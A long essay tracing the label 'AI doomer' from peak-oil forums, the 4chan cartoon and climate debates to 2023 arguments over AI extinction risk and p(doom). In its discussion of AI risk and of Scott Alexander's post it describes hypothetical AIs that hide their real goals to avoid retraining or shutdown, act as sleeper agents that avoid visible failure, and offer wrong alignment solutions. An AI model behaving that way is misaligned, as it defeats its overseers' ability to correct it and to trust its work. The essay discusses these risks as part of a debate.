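# The label "AI doomer": where it came from, how the press took it up, and who accepts it

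## The word "doomer" before AI, and the AI debate it entered

"AI doomer" is a label for a person who fears that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a catastrophe of similar size. It became common in newspapers in 2023, and people still dispute how worried someone must be to count as one. Outsiders use the label more than the people it refers to, who mostly prefer to say that they work on, or care about, AI safety, the research and policy field that tries to prevent harm from AI, including the loss of human control over it. Some call themselves doomers anyway, and a few do so deliberately to reclaim the word and make it less hurtful as an insult.

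In the 2000s, before it was applied to AI, "doomer" meant someone who expected industrial society to collapse as oil ran short. In 2018 it became the name of a cartoon of a depressed young man with a cigarette. From 2019 it became widely known as a word for people who thought it was too late to stop climate catastrophe.

### Peak oil

Peak oil is the idea that world oil production will reach a maximum and then fall for good, since the stock in the ground is finite. In the mid-2000s, people gathered on internet forums to work out what the fall would mean. The doomers among them reasoned that a permanent shortage would bring industrial society down, because food, transport and heating all ran on oil.

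The word "doomer" was in use by July 2006, when Peak Oil Debunked, a blog that opposed the forecasts of collapse, published *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006). The title treats being a doomer as something like a faith, which a person can enter and leave, and the writer continues the comparison by warning readers against adopting "without question the dogma of PO doomerism" (PO is peak oil). The writer still took oil depletion seriously. The post begins by saying that readers who had learned about it were already ahead of most people, and that those who asked what they could do about it were further ahead still. The writer objected to the conclusion that some people drew from the shortage, and to how firmly they held it.

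In March 2008 the Toronto newspaper The Globe and Mail ran Patrick White's "Life after the oil crash", an early report on these forums for general readers. One of his subjects, the Canadian Paul Chefurka, called himself a doomer and ran a website where he urged people to eat lower on the food chain, alter their houses for the hard times ahead and think about not having children. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote advice on surviving the collapse, recommended a positive attitude. There was resignation on the forums too, but both men encouraged people to prepare.

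A year later, the word was being used humorously. Bull (2009), in *Meet The Doomers*, shared a Toronto Star article about two survivalists preparing for life after oil. The Star named "the high priests of the doomer set" as James Howard Kunstler, a critic of American suburbs, and Matt Savinar, founder of the site LifeAfterTheOilCrash.net. According to the newspaper, both men predicted that oil shortages, urban violence, ecological damage and financial chaos would worsen one another until the twenty-first century looked much like the eighteenth. Bull was writing for Raise the Hammer, a site in Hamilton, Ontario, that had published plenty of its own material on peak oil, and he offered the article to anyone who thought the site "nuts" on the subject. He shared the worry, but used "doomer" for people who had taken it further than he had.

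A critic on the blog Bountiful Energy (2010) objected to the oil doomers' certainty. In the critic's account, they believed physics and mathematics implied that the collapse of civilisation was absolutely inevitable, and they generally regarded the argument as beyond question. The critic wrote that they had won thousands of people over to this fringe argument, including a few scientists and at least one member of Congress, and had inspired followers to hoard food, practise survival skills and move to the country to live off the land.

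In these years, "doomer" described anyone who believed the forecast, whether they responded by buying tools, by despairing, or in some way in between.

### The 4chan cartoon

Users of the anonymous message board 4chan had long shared Wojak, a crude drawing of a sad bald man. In 2018 they were making versions of him with names that played on "boomer", the nickname for the generation born after the Second World War. The 30-Year-Old Boomer was a man who had become middle-aged too early. The Zoomer, which mocked the generation then in its teens and early twenties, followed on 21 June 2018, according to the internet-culture news site the Daily Dot, which cites the meme catalogue Know Your Meme.

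The Doomer appeared that September, and accounts differ over where. Kaitlyn Tiffany, in an Atlantic article of February 2020, placed the first appearance on /r9k/, a board where users post about loneliness and failure. Know Your Meme's *Doomer* (2018) puts it on /biz/, the business and finance board, on 16 September, with a second posting on /x/, the paranormal board, two hours later and a third on /r9k/ the next day. /biz/ is the more likely origin, because Know Your Meme opened its entry three days after the first post and dates the posting on each board. The figure picked up part of its later look on /r9k/, where a commenter listed the Doomer's traits beside a still of Ryan Gosling in *Blade Runner 2049*.

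The original caption describes a man of 23 who drinks, has no hope of promotion, runs a high risk of opioid addiction and has not made a friend since 2012. He has tried reading, fashion and weightlifting. One line reads "Cares... but knows there's nothing he can do". The caption is about his own life, not the end of the world. Other users then expanded the character. One version, a Doomer of 21, is "blackpilled" (online slang for having accepted some hopeless truth) about climate change and peak oil, thinks civilisation is about to end and does not believe that politics can change anything. It is unclear whether the first cartoonist knew the word from the oil forums, but this version combines the two uses.

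Some users of /pol/, the politics board, made antisemitic variants, and others there used the figure to talk about their own depression. One of them complained within days that the joke celebrated "a defeatist attitude" and asked why anybody would want that. In November another user posted a 24-year-old Go-Getter character, a former Doomer who has a plan.

Tiffany's article described doomers as young men who have given up on friendship and love and enjoy nothing, because they know that the world is ending. Her main subject was the Doomer Girl, a sketch of a woman with black hair, black clothes and sad eyes that appeared on 4chan in January 2020. Women on Tumblr and elsewhere soon claimed the character from 4chan, an early and small case of reclaiming. Listeners also used the word for playlists of slowed-down post-punk, and in 2020 they were labelling the Belarusian band Molchat Doma "Russian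 doomer music". By then a person could be a doomer by mood or taste, without making any prediction about the future.

### Climate

Critics had already applied the word to environmental writers. In 2014 The New York Times Magazine profiled Paul Kingsnorth, an English author who had attacked the idea of progress in *Uncivilisation*, a 2009 manifesto written with Dougald Hine. The profile reported that critics called him and his sympathisers doomers and nihilists. The word reached the general public in 2019, through commentary on an essay that did not use it.

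In *What If We Stopped Pretending?*, published in The New Yorker on 8 September, the American novelist Franzen (2019) argued that climate catastrophe was coming and that people should admit they could not prevent it. He took about two degrees Celsius of warming as the point of no return. Staying below it, he wrote, would require every major polluting country to impose drastic conservation and rebuild its economy, governments to spend vast sums without wasting them, and overwhelming numbers of people to accept high taxes and a reduced way of life without revolting. He wrote that the world missed the target in every scenario he considered.

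The essay makes that forecast more clearly than it expresses resignation. Franzen wrote that "half measures are better than no measures", because halving emissions would soften the near-term effects and put off the point of no return. He thought cutting emissions was right even if it did no good. He wanted people to drop the belief that an all-out war on climate change could still succeed. He argued that it took money from disaster preparation and relief, and attention from smaller things that people could still save. He had heard the objection that such talk would discourage everyone, and called it patronising and, given how little thirty years of encouragement had achieved, ineffectual.

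Climate scientists, advocates and journalists quickly disputed Franzen's reading of the science on social media, as KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, reported. The environmental group NRDC's *Fight for Climate Action or “Stop Pretending”?* called the essay "climate defeatism" and described it as passive but related to denial. Current Affairs' *Franzen’s Privileged Climate Resignation Is Deadly And Useless* (2019) summarized it as "We're doomed so just garden and be nice". Franzen does close with a small farm in Santa Cruz that employs homeless people, but the summary omits that he wanted emissions cut. Schmitz (2019), in *Giving up false hope*, written for a sustainability institute in Potsdam, defended Franzen but still called his attitude fatalism, uncomfortable but possibly a better spur to action than unrealistic optimism. The essay was a great success in Facebook groups such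 as the Near Term Human Extinction Support Group, where people did think the end was near.

Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria in England, went further than Franzen. In his paper "Deep Adaptation", he argued that climate change had made the collapse of society inevitable and that it would come within about a decade. After an academic journal rejected the paper, he put it online himself in July 2018. By March 2020 people had downloaded it more than half a million times. That month, in the BBC's *The 'climate doomers' preparing for society to fall apart*, Jack Hunter called it the closest thing to a manifesto for a generation of "self-described 'climate doomers'".

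Hunter's subjects behaved much like the people on the oil forums. Rachel Ingrams, a mother of three in Sheffield, had bought a greenhouse and water butts and was taking her two youngest daughters on a 450-mile round trip every six weeks to learn foraging. She did not think anyone could save the human race. Lionel Kirbyshire, a 60-year-old former chemicals engineer, had sold his house in Bedfordshire and moved with his wife to a small town in Fife because he expected mayhem in the crowded south. Hunter writes that the followers describe themselves as doomers, but none of those he quotes does so. According to a later profile of Bendell in Grist, an American environmental magazine, some people call them doomers, but they might consider themselves realists, preppers or truth-tellers.

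Michael Mann, a prominent climate scientist, said in Hunter's report that Bendell's paper was wrong because no credible evidence pointed to inevitable near-term collapse. He also said its "doomist framing" was "disabling" and would take people down "the very same path of inaction as outright climate change denial", which was why fossil-fuel interests loved it. Myles Allen, a climate physicist at Oxford, agreed that plenty of people were using catastrophism to argue that reducing emissions was pointless.

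The second charge is about how readers behave, and the evidence on it is mixed. Bendell replied that many leaders of Extinction Rebellion, the British protest movement, had read his paper and left their jobs to campaign full time. The Grist profile also describes readers quitting work to join the movement, and adds that this surprised Bendell, who had not seen getting arrested as the obvious response to what he wrote. But critics of "doomism" cited social-science research finding that talk of doom overwhelms people until they stop paying attention, and most of the followers Hunter met were digging gardens and planning moves, which does little to reduce other people's emissions. On the science, not every expert sided with Mann. Will Steffen, of Australia's Climate Council, could not say that Bendell was right but would not rule it out. In 2020 Bendell made some corrections and added a caveat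 that he could not prove collapse was certain.

At the end of that year, Grist (2020) included "doomer" in its annual glossary of climate words, defining it as "Someone who is convinced the world is headed straight for all-out collapse." The definition contains only a forecast, but the explanation underneath describes doomerism as the view that only a miracle can prevent collapse, "so why even bother to try and stop it?" The word therefore covers both a forecast of catastrophe and resignation to it, and the earlier cases show that a person can hold one without the other. Franzen made the forecast and still wanted emissions cut, while the first 4chan Doomer was resigned to everything but forecast nothing beyond his own bad luck. Someone who calls another person a doomer need not specify which idea is meant, and listeners are free to assume both. The difference matters to the person being described,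 because listeners can ask for the evidence behind a forecast, whereas resignation is a fault of character that gives them a reason to stop listening.

"OK, boomer" spread in 2019 as young people's retort to their elders. They used it to dismiss the speaker as a type of person instead of answering the remark. Grist played on the rhyme by proposing "OK, doomer" as the motto for 2020.

### Doom in the AI debate

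The Grist profile of Bendell mentions in passing that climate change has become only one possibility in scientists' discussions of what might end civilisation, overshadowed by nuclear war and artificial intelligence. People who worried about AI had their own vocabulary long before anyone called them doomers, and three of its terms recur throughout the label's later history.

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its usual sense in 2002, which emphasizes permanence. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. A future in which people survive but permanently lose all say over what happens to them would count as existential even if nobody died.

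Most versions of the worry concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly any mental task a human can. The argument is that companies are trying to build AGI and may succeed, and that the resulting systems may come to surpass people. Engineers train such systems on data and feedback rather than writing out their goals, so a system may end up pursuing something nobody intended. If it is also more capable than the people in charge of it, they may be unable to correct it or switch it off, making the mistake permanent. A related worry is that people will deliberately use such systems for mass harm. Some sceptics think AGI is far off, some doubt that trained systems will have goals in any dangerous sense, and others expect faults to show up early, while they can still be fixed.

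On this argument, the outcome depends on what people do next. Oil doomers believed that geology made disaster unavoidable, and Franzen believed that human nature did. Companies are building AI, and could in principle build it differently, later or not at all. A person can therefore hold a very gloomy forecast about AI and spend every working day trying to stop it from coming true, so the resignation in the older meaning of "doomer" was an awkward fit from the start.

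The third term is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to such a disaster. It borrows the notation of probability theory, in which P(A) is the chance that A happens. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use it, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong. LessWrong is the web forum of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people interested in clear reasoning who took up AI risk early. For years, rationalists and AI researchers used the term as shorthand. It became more widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and two of the most eminent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI.

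Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, puts the chance of catastrophe above 95 per cent. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put it below 0.01 per cent and thought an asteroid was more likely to wipe people out. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within a hundred years. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 14.4 per cent, which suggests that a minority gave very high estimates.

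Estimates of p(doom) vary partly because people disagree and partly because they mean different outcomes and time spans. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave about 50 per cent for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20 per cent for AI taking over. Either could be called his p(doom), depending on what the asker means by doom. Hinton has also given two figures, more than 50 per cent on his own judgment alone and 10 to 20 per cent after allowing for the views of less worried colleagues. Bengio reached his 20 per cent by combining an even chance of human-level AI within a decade with a better-than-even chance that the AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. Those chances multiply to a little over 25 per cent, so the arithmetic was loose, as it tends to be with these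 figures. In January 2024 Isaac King urged LessWrong's readers to stop talking about p(doom) altogether, and some observers see the number chiefly as a way for people to show they have thought about the risk.

The best-known public expression of the concern is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". They assumed that the risk could be reduced, but did not say how large it was, when it might arrive or what governments should do about it.

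The statement was short enough that people who agreed on little else could sign it. Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did the heads of three companies then racing to build the technology: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, the congressman Ted Lieu and the musician Grimes. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, put his p(doom) above 80 per cent later that year, while Altman has since said only that his is above zero. LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

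## How the word reached AI, 2022 to mid-2023

On April Fools' Day 2022 Yudkowsky published a post on LessWrong that readers usually call "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and was not going to try very hard either. Since he thought survival was out of reach, he proposed that people help humanity die with a little more dignity. He still wanted them to keep working, but he thought anyone who cared only about the final outcome would lose heart, because doubling a chance close to zero leaves it close to zero. He asked readers to count each improvement in the odds, however small, as dignity gained.

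Readers disagreed about how literally to take him. Some pointed to the date, and one thought he meant only that success looked very hard. Another was disappointed to see him "doomposting". The post's outlook was close to what "doomer" already meant in the climate debate.

### The earliest traceable uses

In the week of 10 April a LessWrong user asked the site to explain why humanity was as doomed by AGI as Yudkowsky believed. The answers frightened the user, who then asked for the opposite case in a second thread, *Convince me that humanity isn't doomed by AGI*. Several commenters argued from the limits of intelligence, saying for instance that a very clever machine would still need laboratories, electricity and time, and that its plans could fail like anyone else's. Another commenter thought nobody could forecast such things more than a few years ahead, and another expected experiments to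 make alignment easier as AGI came closer.

One sceptic replied, writing of "the AI doomer side" and "doomerism". They thought that doomers made long arguments from mathematics and hand-waving, and that a short objection could still defeat those arguments. The sceptic argued that when a calculation contradicts a rule of thumb that has always held, the calculation is probably wrong. The rule here was that technical progress turns out well, and the sceptic compared the worried side to people who would once have banned the printing press. They blamed doomerism's "negative reputation" largely on its arguments being longer and more exciting than the replies to them, but conceded that it was bad to dismiss every prediction of doom for that reason.

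The commenter seems to have taken the word from its wider use. He or she treats doomerism as a general habit that readers will recognise and probably dislike, and adds "AI" to specify which kind.

This is the earliest example that is easy to trace, but people may have said "AI doomer" earlier on Twitter or in conversation. LessWrong users already talked about doom and p(doom), and could easily have gone from those terms to "doomer". The example may also be later than April 2022, because the thread stayed open to replies. Another reply describes large language models as fairly well aligned by default, which sounds more like a comment from 2023.

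The accelerationists later used "doomer" as an insult, but not when their movement began. In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, the movement of people who want AI built faster and see caution as the main danger. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, people responded with a mixture of approval, criticism and bewilderment. The name plays on effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members had come to regard AI as one of the world's gravest problems.

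On 10 July Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), another anonymous founder, set out the movement's thinking in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argued from physics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism all do this. They also cited a theorem from evolutionary biology that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. They reasoned that regulation slows the progress of civilisation by reducing variety, and that people should use markets to find out what a new technology is good for. They had no particular loyalty to biological life and expected intelligence to spread to the stars in some other form.

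They called the people who disagreed with them "anti-AGI factions of EA", "proponents of deceleration" and "AGI alarmists", and accused them of fear-mongering. "Doomer" is not among these names, which suggests that it was not yet the accelerationists' standard word in mid-2022.

### Spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within months many more people were worrying in public about where AI was heading. According to TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, published in the autumn of 2023, the doomers rose to fame shortly after the release, helped by open letters and television interviews.

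The first of those letters came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on the press and the technology industry, dated it to 22 March 2023 in *2023*, Techdirt's review of the year. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Elon Musk signed it four months before he announced his own AI company.

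Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In Time magazine the same month, he called for governments to shut down all the large computer farms where companies train their most powerful AIs. He wanted an international treaty to keep them shut, with signatories willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. At about the same time, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, warned in The New York Times that people had "summoned an alien intelligence".

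Until then, the people who feared extinction had mostly argued with one another and had little need for a name outsiders would understand. Now journalists, executives and politicians were arguing about them. "AI safety" also covered a good deal of ordinary engineering, and "existential risk" was a term for the danger, not for the people who feared it. "Doomer" was short, and many readers knew it from climate articles or the 4chan cartoon.

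### Shorthand among the worried

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten has a large following among rationalists, published *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* on 13 March 2023, nine days before the date on the pause letter. He did not define "doomer", and evidently expected readers to know it.

Alexander put his own estimate of the risk at about 33 per cent, and thought it "very plausible that we die". He also listed others' estimates, which ran from 2 per cent for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, through about 30 per cent for the average person working on alignment, to more than 90 per cent for Yudkowsky. He worried that the list made Yudkowsky look like the only person above 50 per cent, and explained that he had trouble thinking of "other doomers" who were well known and had published a number. The doomers in this post are therefore the most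 pessimistic members of a community in which nearly everyone is worried, and the brackets in the title imply that being one is a matter of degree.

He also described what divided them from people like himself. He is optimistic because he expects many generations of AI to come between today's systems and one able to kill everybody. He expects some of these AIs to be as clever as the greatest human scientists and at least partly cooperative. Millions of them could work on alignment, or on defences against weapons a hostile AI might design, before such an AI existed.

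Doomers answer that some of those helpers may be sleeper agents. Alexander imagined an AI that people train to make cake but that, because of a training fault, really wants sugar and fat molecules in some peculiar crystal arrangement. It knows that people would retrain it or switch it off if it made the crystals, so it keeps baking and waits. If people asked such AIs to solve alignment, they might get a convincing but wrong solution. Watching for failures would not help, since a clever sleeper agent would avoid failing where anyone could see.

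Whether that is likely depends on several questions Alexander could not settle: whether AIs of middling ability will have a single fixed goal or, like most people, a muddle of them; whether people can check a solution to alignment more easily than they can find one; and how suddenly AI might jump from moderate to overwhelming ability, since a sudden jump would leave the helpers no time to act. He leaned towards the hopeful answer on most of these, but credited his conversations with doomers for making the sleeper-agent argument clear to him. He used "doomer" for people whose reasoning he respected and most of whose premises he shared.

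Others in the same circles also used it casually. Later in 2023 a LessWrong commenter reported that it was common at Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, and at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the field, and that people there often meant no insult. Another LessWrong user's undated post, *Open letter to doomers*, used it as a greeting: "Hey, I'm a doomer. Are you a doomer?" These scattered reports are little evidence of how many people talked this way.

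### Dismissal

Yann LeCun used "doomer" for everyone Alexander had listed at the alarming end, and for their ideas as a whole. He was doing so on Twitter by mid-April 2023, when Weiss-Blatt quoted his posts in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. "Rhetoric from AI doomers is not just ridiculous," he wrote. "It's dangerous and unethical." She presented this as a response to Yudkowsky's article in Time. LeCun also wrote that "AI doomism" was becoming indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion, with prophecies about a nonexistent all-powerful being.

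Critics of the oil and climate doomers had made both complaints before. But the climate scientist Michael Mann accepted that the climate was in danger, and objected that talk of inevitable collapse would make people give up. LeCun thought the danger from AI was imaginary, and was alarmed that Yudkowsky's readers might act on their belief in it.

In a blog post called *AI doomers will doom us*, Vivek Haldar made the practical version of this objection. He argued that a moratorium on advanced AI would need a worldwide authority able to inspect every data centre, and chips that reported suspicious training runs to it. He thought this amounted to a police state that would satisfy a "doomer cabal". Yudkowsky had asked for controls on the largest computer farms, which are harder to hide than ordinary machines, so it is debatable how far the surveillance would have to reach. But Haldar was objecting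 to a policy, and someone who thought extinction quite possible could have made the same objection.

Richard Hanania, an American political commentator, tried to show that the doomers were probably wrong by arithmetic. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* he supposed that there were ten separate arguments against them, each with only a 20 per cent chance of being right. All ten would have to fail for the doomers to be correct. Each fails with probability 0.8, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

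1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

He then listed eight such arguments with probabilities that he said he had made up. He gave 25 per cent, for example, to the argument that extra intelligence brings rapidly diminishing returns. His calculation works only if the arguments are independent and any one of them, if true, would prevent catastrophe. If intelligence turns out to be very powerful, several of the arguments might fail together, and the chance that at least one is true would be lower. Hanania still treats the doomers' position as one that can be weighed, which is closer to Alexander's use of the word than to LeCun's. By his figures, the doomers have an 11 per cent chance of being right, well above the 5 per cent that the median AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey.

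The word became routine among accelerationists. When Beff Jezos and bayeslord debated AI safety on the podcast Moment of Zen, the producers titled one segment "Doomerism has an unpriced opportunity cost of upside", meaning that people who want to delay AI overlook the benefits everyone would lose by waiting. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* described accelerationists as sincere people who believed that "AI Doomers", which the contributor defined as AI safety advocates, were standing in the way of long life, prosperity and the settlement of the galaxy. Used this way, the term applied to safety advocates whether they put the risk at 5 per cent or 95.

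The most prominent investor on that side was Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2023 he published an essay arguing that AI would save the world, and in October a longer manifesto in praise of technology and markets. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, discussed the manifesto in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*. She reported that Andreessen thought people who delay life-saving AI were no better than murderers, and that accelerationists dismiss their critics as "doomers" or "decels" (short for decelerationists). Both labels are from her description of how the movement talks, not a quotation from Andreessen. He made the same moral argument as the one on the podcast, but counted the lost benefits in lives.

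### Accusation

Weiss-Blatt was more interested in motives. Her article of mid-April 2023 begins with Altman, who had said that the bad outcome for AI was "lights out for all of us" and that people should be happy his company was a little scared. Following the Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant, she argued that such talk was marketing, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. She compared this to the alarm about disinformation in 2019, which had strengthened Facebook's case to advertisers that it could persuade anyone of anything. She also cited Altman's 2016 remark that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and a piece of land in Big Sur in case the world ended, preparations much like those of the peak-oil survivalists.

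She was harsher on Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris. Altman at least had products to sell, she wrote, whereas for these two the panic was the product and the source of their income. To show where the money came from, she noted that Musk had launched the Future of Life Institute in 2015 with a donation of 10 million dollars, and that his foundation supplied 3.5 million of the institute's 4 million euros in 2021. These figures show how far the institute depended on one rich man who feared AI, but not that anyone there was pretending to be afraid, and they have no bearing on whether the fear was justified.

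By then people were unsure whom the word covered. On 2 April Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising claims about what AI can do, had asked on Twitter whether he counted. He doubted that robots would take over the world, but he was very worried that a glut of convincing misinformation would undermine democracy. Partly in reply, Weiss-Blatt defined an AI doomer in Techdirt as someone who makes up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, has no evidence for them, and has watched or read too much science fiction. Under this definition, the doomer also says that AI must be stopped because of its godlike power, that only he and a chosen few can stop it, and that frightened people should therefore give him money. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, added the criterion that doomers ignore the costs of what they propose. Weiss-Blatt required a person to meet every criterion,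 and judged that Harris and Yudkowsky did but Marcus did not.

This definition treats the fears as baseless, so it excludes anyone with good evidence for them. It also excludes worried researchers who asked for no money. Weiss-Blatt did not keep to it herself. She included Altman among her influential doomers, although he was building the technology and not asking anyone to stop it. In the comments, her readers nominated Nick Bostrom, Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others. When one reader offered a recent interview with Bostrom as proof, another objected that it was "hardly 'AI doomer'", since Bostrom had said only that the arrival of superintelligent machines would carry significant risks, including existential ones.

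The definition also leaves out resignation. Critics of climate doomers had accused them of giving up, but the AI doomers Weiss-Blatt described campaigned, lobbied and raised funds, and she objected to their energy.

In June 2024 the philosopher Émile P. Torres criticized the doomers on different grounds from Weiss-Blatt, who thought that AI was a normal technology and that the alarm was the problem. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres called the race to build AGI dangerous and argued that nobody had done more to start it than the people who said AGI might kill everyone.

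Torres had a good deal of evidence. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, regards AGI as the biggest danger of the century. He was an early investor in DeepMind, and in 2021 he put $25 million into Anthropic and led the $124 million funding round that helped it start. In 2006 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promise and danger of AGI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. After the conference Hassabis visited the house of Peter Thiel, another founder of the summit, and left with a promise of $1.85 million. Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "got many of us interested in AGI" and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

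Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, as Torres acknowledged. The evidence shows that people worried about AI supplied money, introductions and enthusiasm at several important moments, but it does not establish Torres's further suggestion that there would probably be no race without the doomers. Hassabis and Legg already had talks on AGI to give when they arrived at the summit, so they chiefly gained an investor there. Torres explained the apparent contradiction by saying that many doomers think someone will build AGI whatever they do, and would rather it were people who worry about safety. Torres found it farcical that some of the doomers most responsible for the race were now telling policymakers to look to them for solutions.

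The argument depends on using "doomer" broadly. Torres called Yudkowsky the most famous doomer in the world, and also found "doomer concerns" in Altman, Musk, Legg and Dario Amodei, because each had said that AGI might destroy humanity. Some of these men would not be doomers by Alexander's standard. Yudkowsky, who wanted the laboratories closed, has little in common with the people running them.

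### The claim that opponents coined it

The evidence that opponents invented the label as a slur is weak, though people who dislike it often assume they did. The strongest evidence is the sceptic's comment on LessWrong, which is unfriendly and may date from April 2022. But it is a single comment in a regular discussion on the worried community's own site, and it shows no sign of a campaign. The accelerationists had the most obvious motive to invent an insult, but their founding notes of July 2022 do not use this one. Alexander was using "doomer" in a friendly way in March 2023, before the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article in Time and Weiss-Blatt's definition. His use also came before LeCun's remark about the rhetoric of AI doomers, if that remark was a reply to the Time article, as Weiss-Blatt presented it.

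Nobody had to coin "doomer" for the AI debate. The word had suggested dogma or defeat since the oil forums, and anyone who had seen it in writing about climate change or on 4chan could have applied it to AI independently, as several people probably did. The dates fit better with both sides picking up the word, and prominent critics beginning to use it as an insult before a large audience in the spring of 2023.

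People knew different uses of the word depending on where they spent their time. When the LessWrong commenter described the casual talk in the Berkeley offices, another user was surprised that anyone said "doomer" in person. On Twitter, this user had mostly seen it used as an insult by people who did not believe in the risk.

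## The 2023 attempt on LessWrong to retire the word

In 2023 a LessWrong user wrote a post listing reasons not to say "doomer". The word had become a common term for people who were pessimistic about AI, and the author was mainly trying to reach acquaintances who had picked it up without meaning to mock anyone. Some of them worked in the Berkeley offices where AI safety researchers used it casually. The author was not confident enough to tell everybody to stop, and asked for objections. Commenters raised some, and several thought the word would be hard to replace.

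### The case against the word

The author's main worry was that the word turns a belief into an identity. They quoted the essayist and investor Paul Graham, who argued that people cannot have a fruitful argument about anything that has become part of who they are. Graham's examples were politics and religion, but he thought the same could happen with Ford and Chevrolet pickup trucks. In the author's view, someone who concludes from evidence that AI will probably cause a catastrophe can change their mind when the evidence changes, but calling them a doomer treats that conclusion as joining a side.

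People tend to believe what those around them believe, so the more and less worried already form clusters. The author thought that naming the clusters made it easier to treat them as tribes. People would then discuss one another instead of the evidence, because it is "much easier to dismiss people than arguments". Anyone who changed their mind would also become the odd one out among their friends. The author regretted showing surprise when someone gave an unexpected p(doom), because it put pressure on that person. That pressure came from the number, not the word "doomer", so banning the word would have removed only part of the problem.

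The author also objected that outsiders had chosen the name. The people it described seemed to call themselves doomers much less often than others called them that, and on Twitter the word was frequently an insult. It also sounded like "boomer", already a put-down. The author wrote that in most other settings people would think it hostile to give a group a name it had not chosen and mostly did not use.

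The author conceded that the word might not have started out as an insult, and that many people on Twitter only wanted something shorter than "person with high P(Doom) who is worried about AI". People who share a belief also have little reason to label it among themselves, so the rarity of the self-label did not prove that they disliked it. Rationalists had come to accept "Rats", which may have begun as a jibe, and "doomer" might become acceptable in the same way. The author still thought that people would then be identified by a forecast about AI, which ought to be easy to revise, whereas being a rationalist is a fairly stable membership.

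The last objection was that nobody could be sure what the word meant. The author had begun the post believing that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above 80 per cent or so. They then asked a few people at a party, and the answers differed. The author listed these definitions:

- someone whose p(doom) is about 80 per cent or higher;
- someone who is generally worried about AI and thinks it a big problem, even if their p(doom) is as low as 5 per cent;
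- someone in the cluster of researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), such as Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Evan Hubinger.

The size of the group depends greatly on the definition. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5 per cent, so about half the field would qualify as generally worried. The MIRI definition would cover a few dozen people at most, and it depends more on a school of thought than on a number. Dan Hendrycks, who put his p(doom) above 80 per cent in December 2023, ran an organisation other than MIRI. Hubinger later became alignment lead at Anthropic, and in September 2026 he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. That is a minimum for a single decade, so his overall figure may be much higher, but nobody could tell from it whether he belongs in the 80 per cent group.

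The author recommended that people say what they mean, for example "people who assign 80+% to Doom" or "people who think AI is worth worrying about". These phrases are clumsy, but the author thought that might be an advantage, since the extra words would discourage talk about people and leave more room for talk about arguments. For anyone who needed something shorter, the author suggested "AI pessimist" for a person who thinks a bad outcome quite likely, and "AI concerned" for one who thinks it possible enough to worry about.

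### The replies

One commenter thought the word made hardly any difference. The commenter blamed the tribalism on social media where people share posts with their followers, and said that people who insist on using Twitter will have their sanity eroded whatever words they use. The reports from Berkeley give this some support, because people there often used the word without meaning an insult. But the worry about identity remains, because even friendly colleagues can find it awkward to leave a group that has a name.

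Another commenter asked why the post was on LessWrong when the people using the word as an insult were on Twitter. They expected critics there to shrug and say that the worried side had started it by calling them "AI Risk Deniers". When someone asked whether anybody had really done that, the commenter recalled a meme from one of two accounts on the worried side but could not find it. The author explained that the post was for people who still wanted a productive discussion and had adopted "doomer" because it was spreading.

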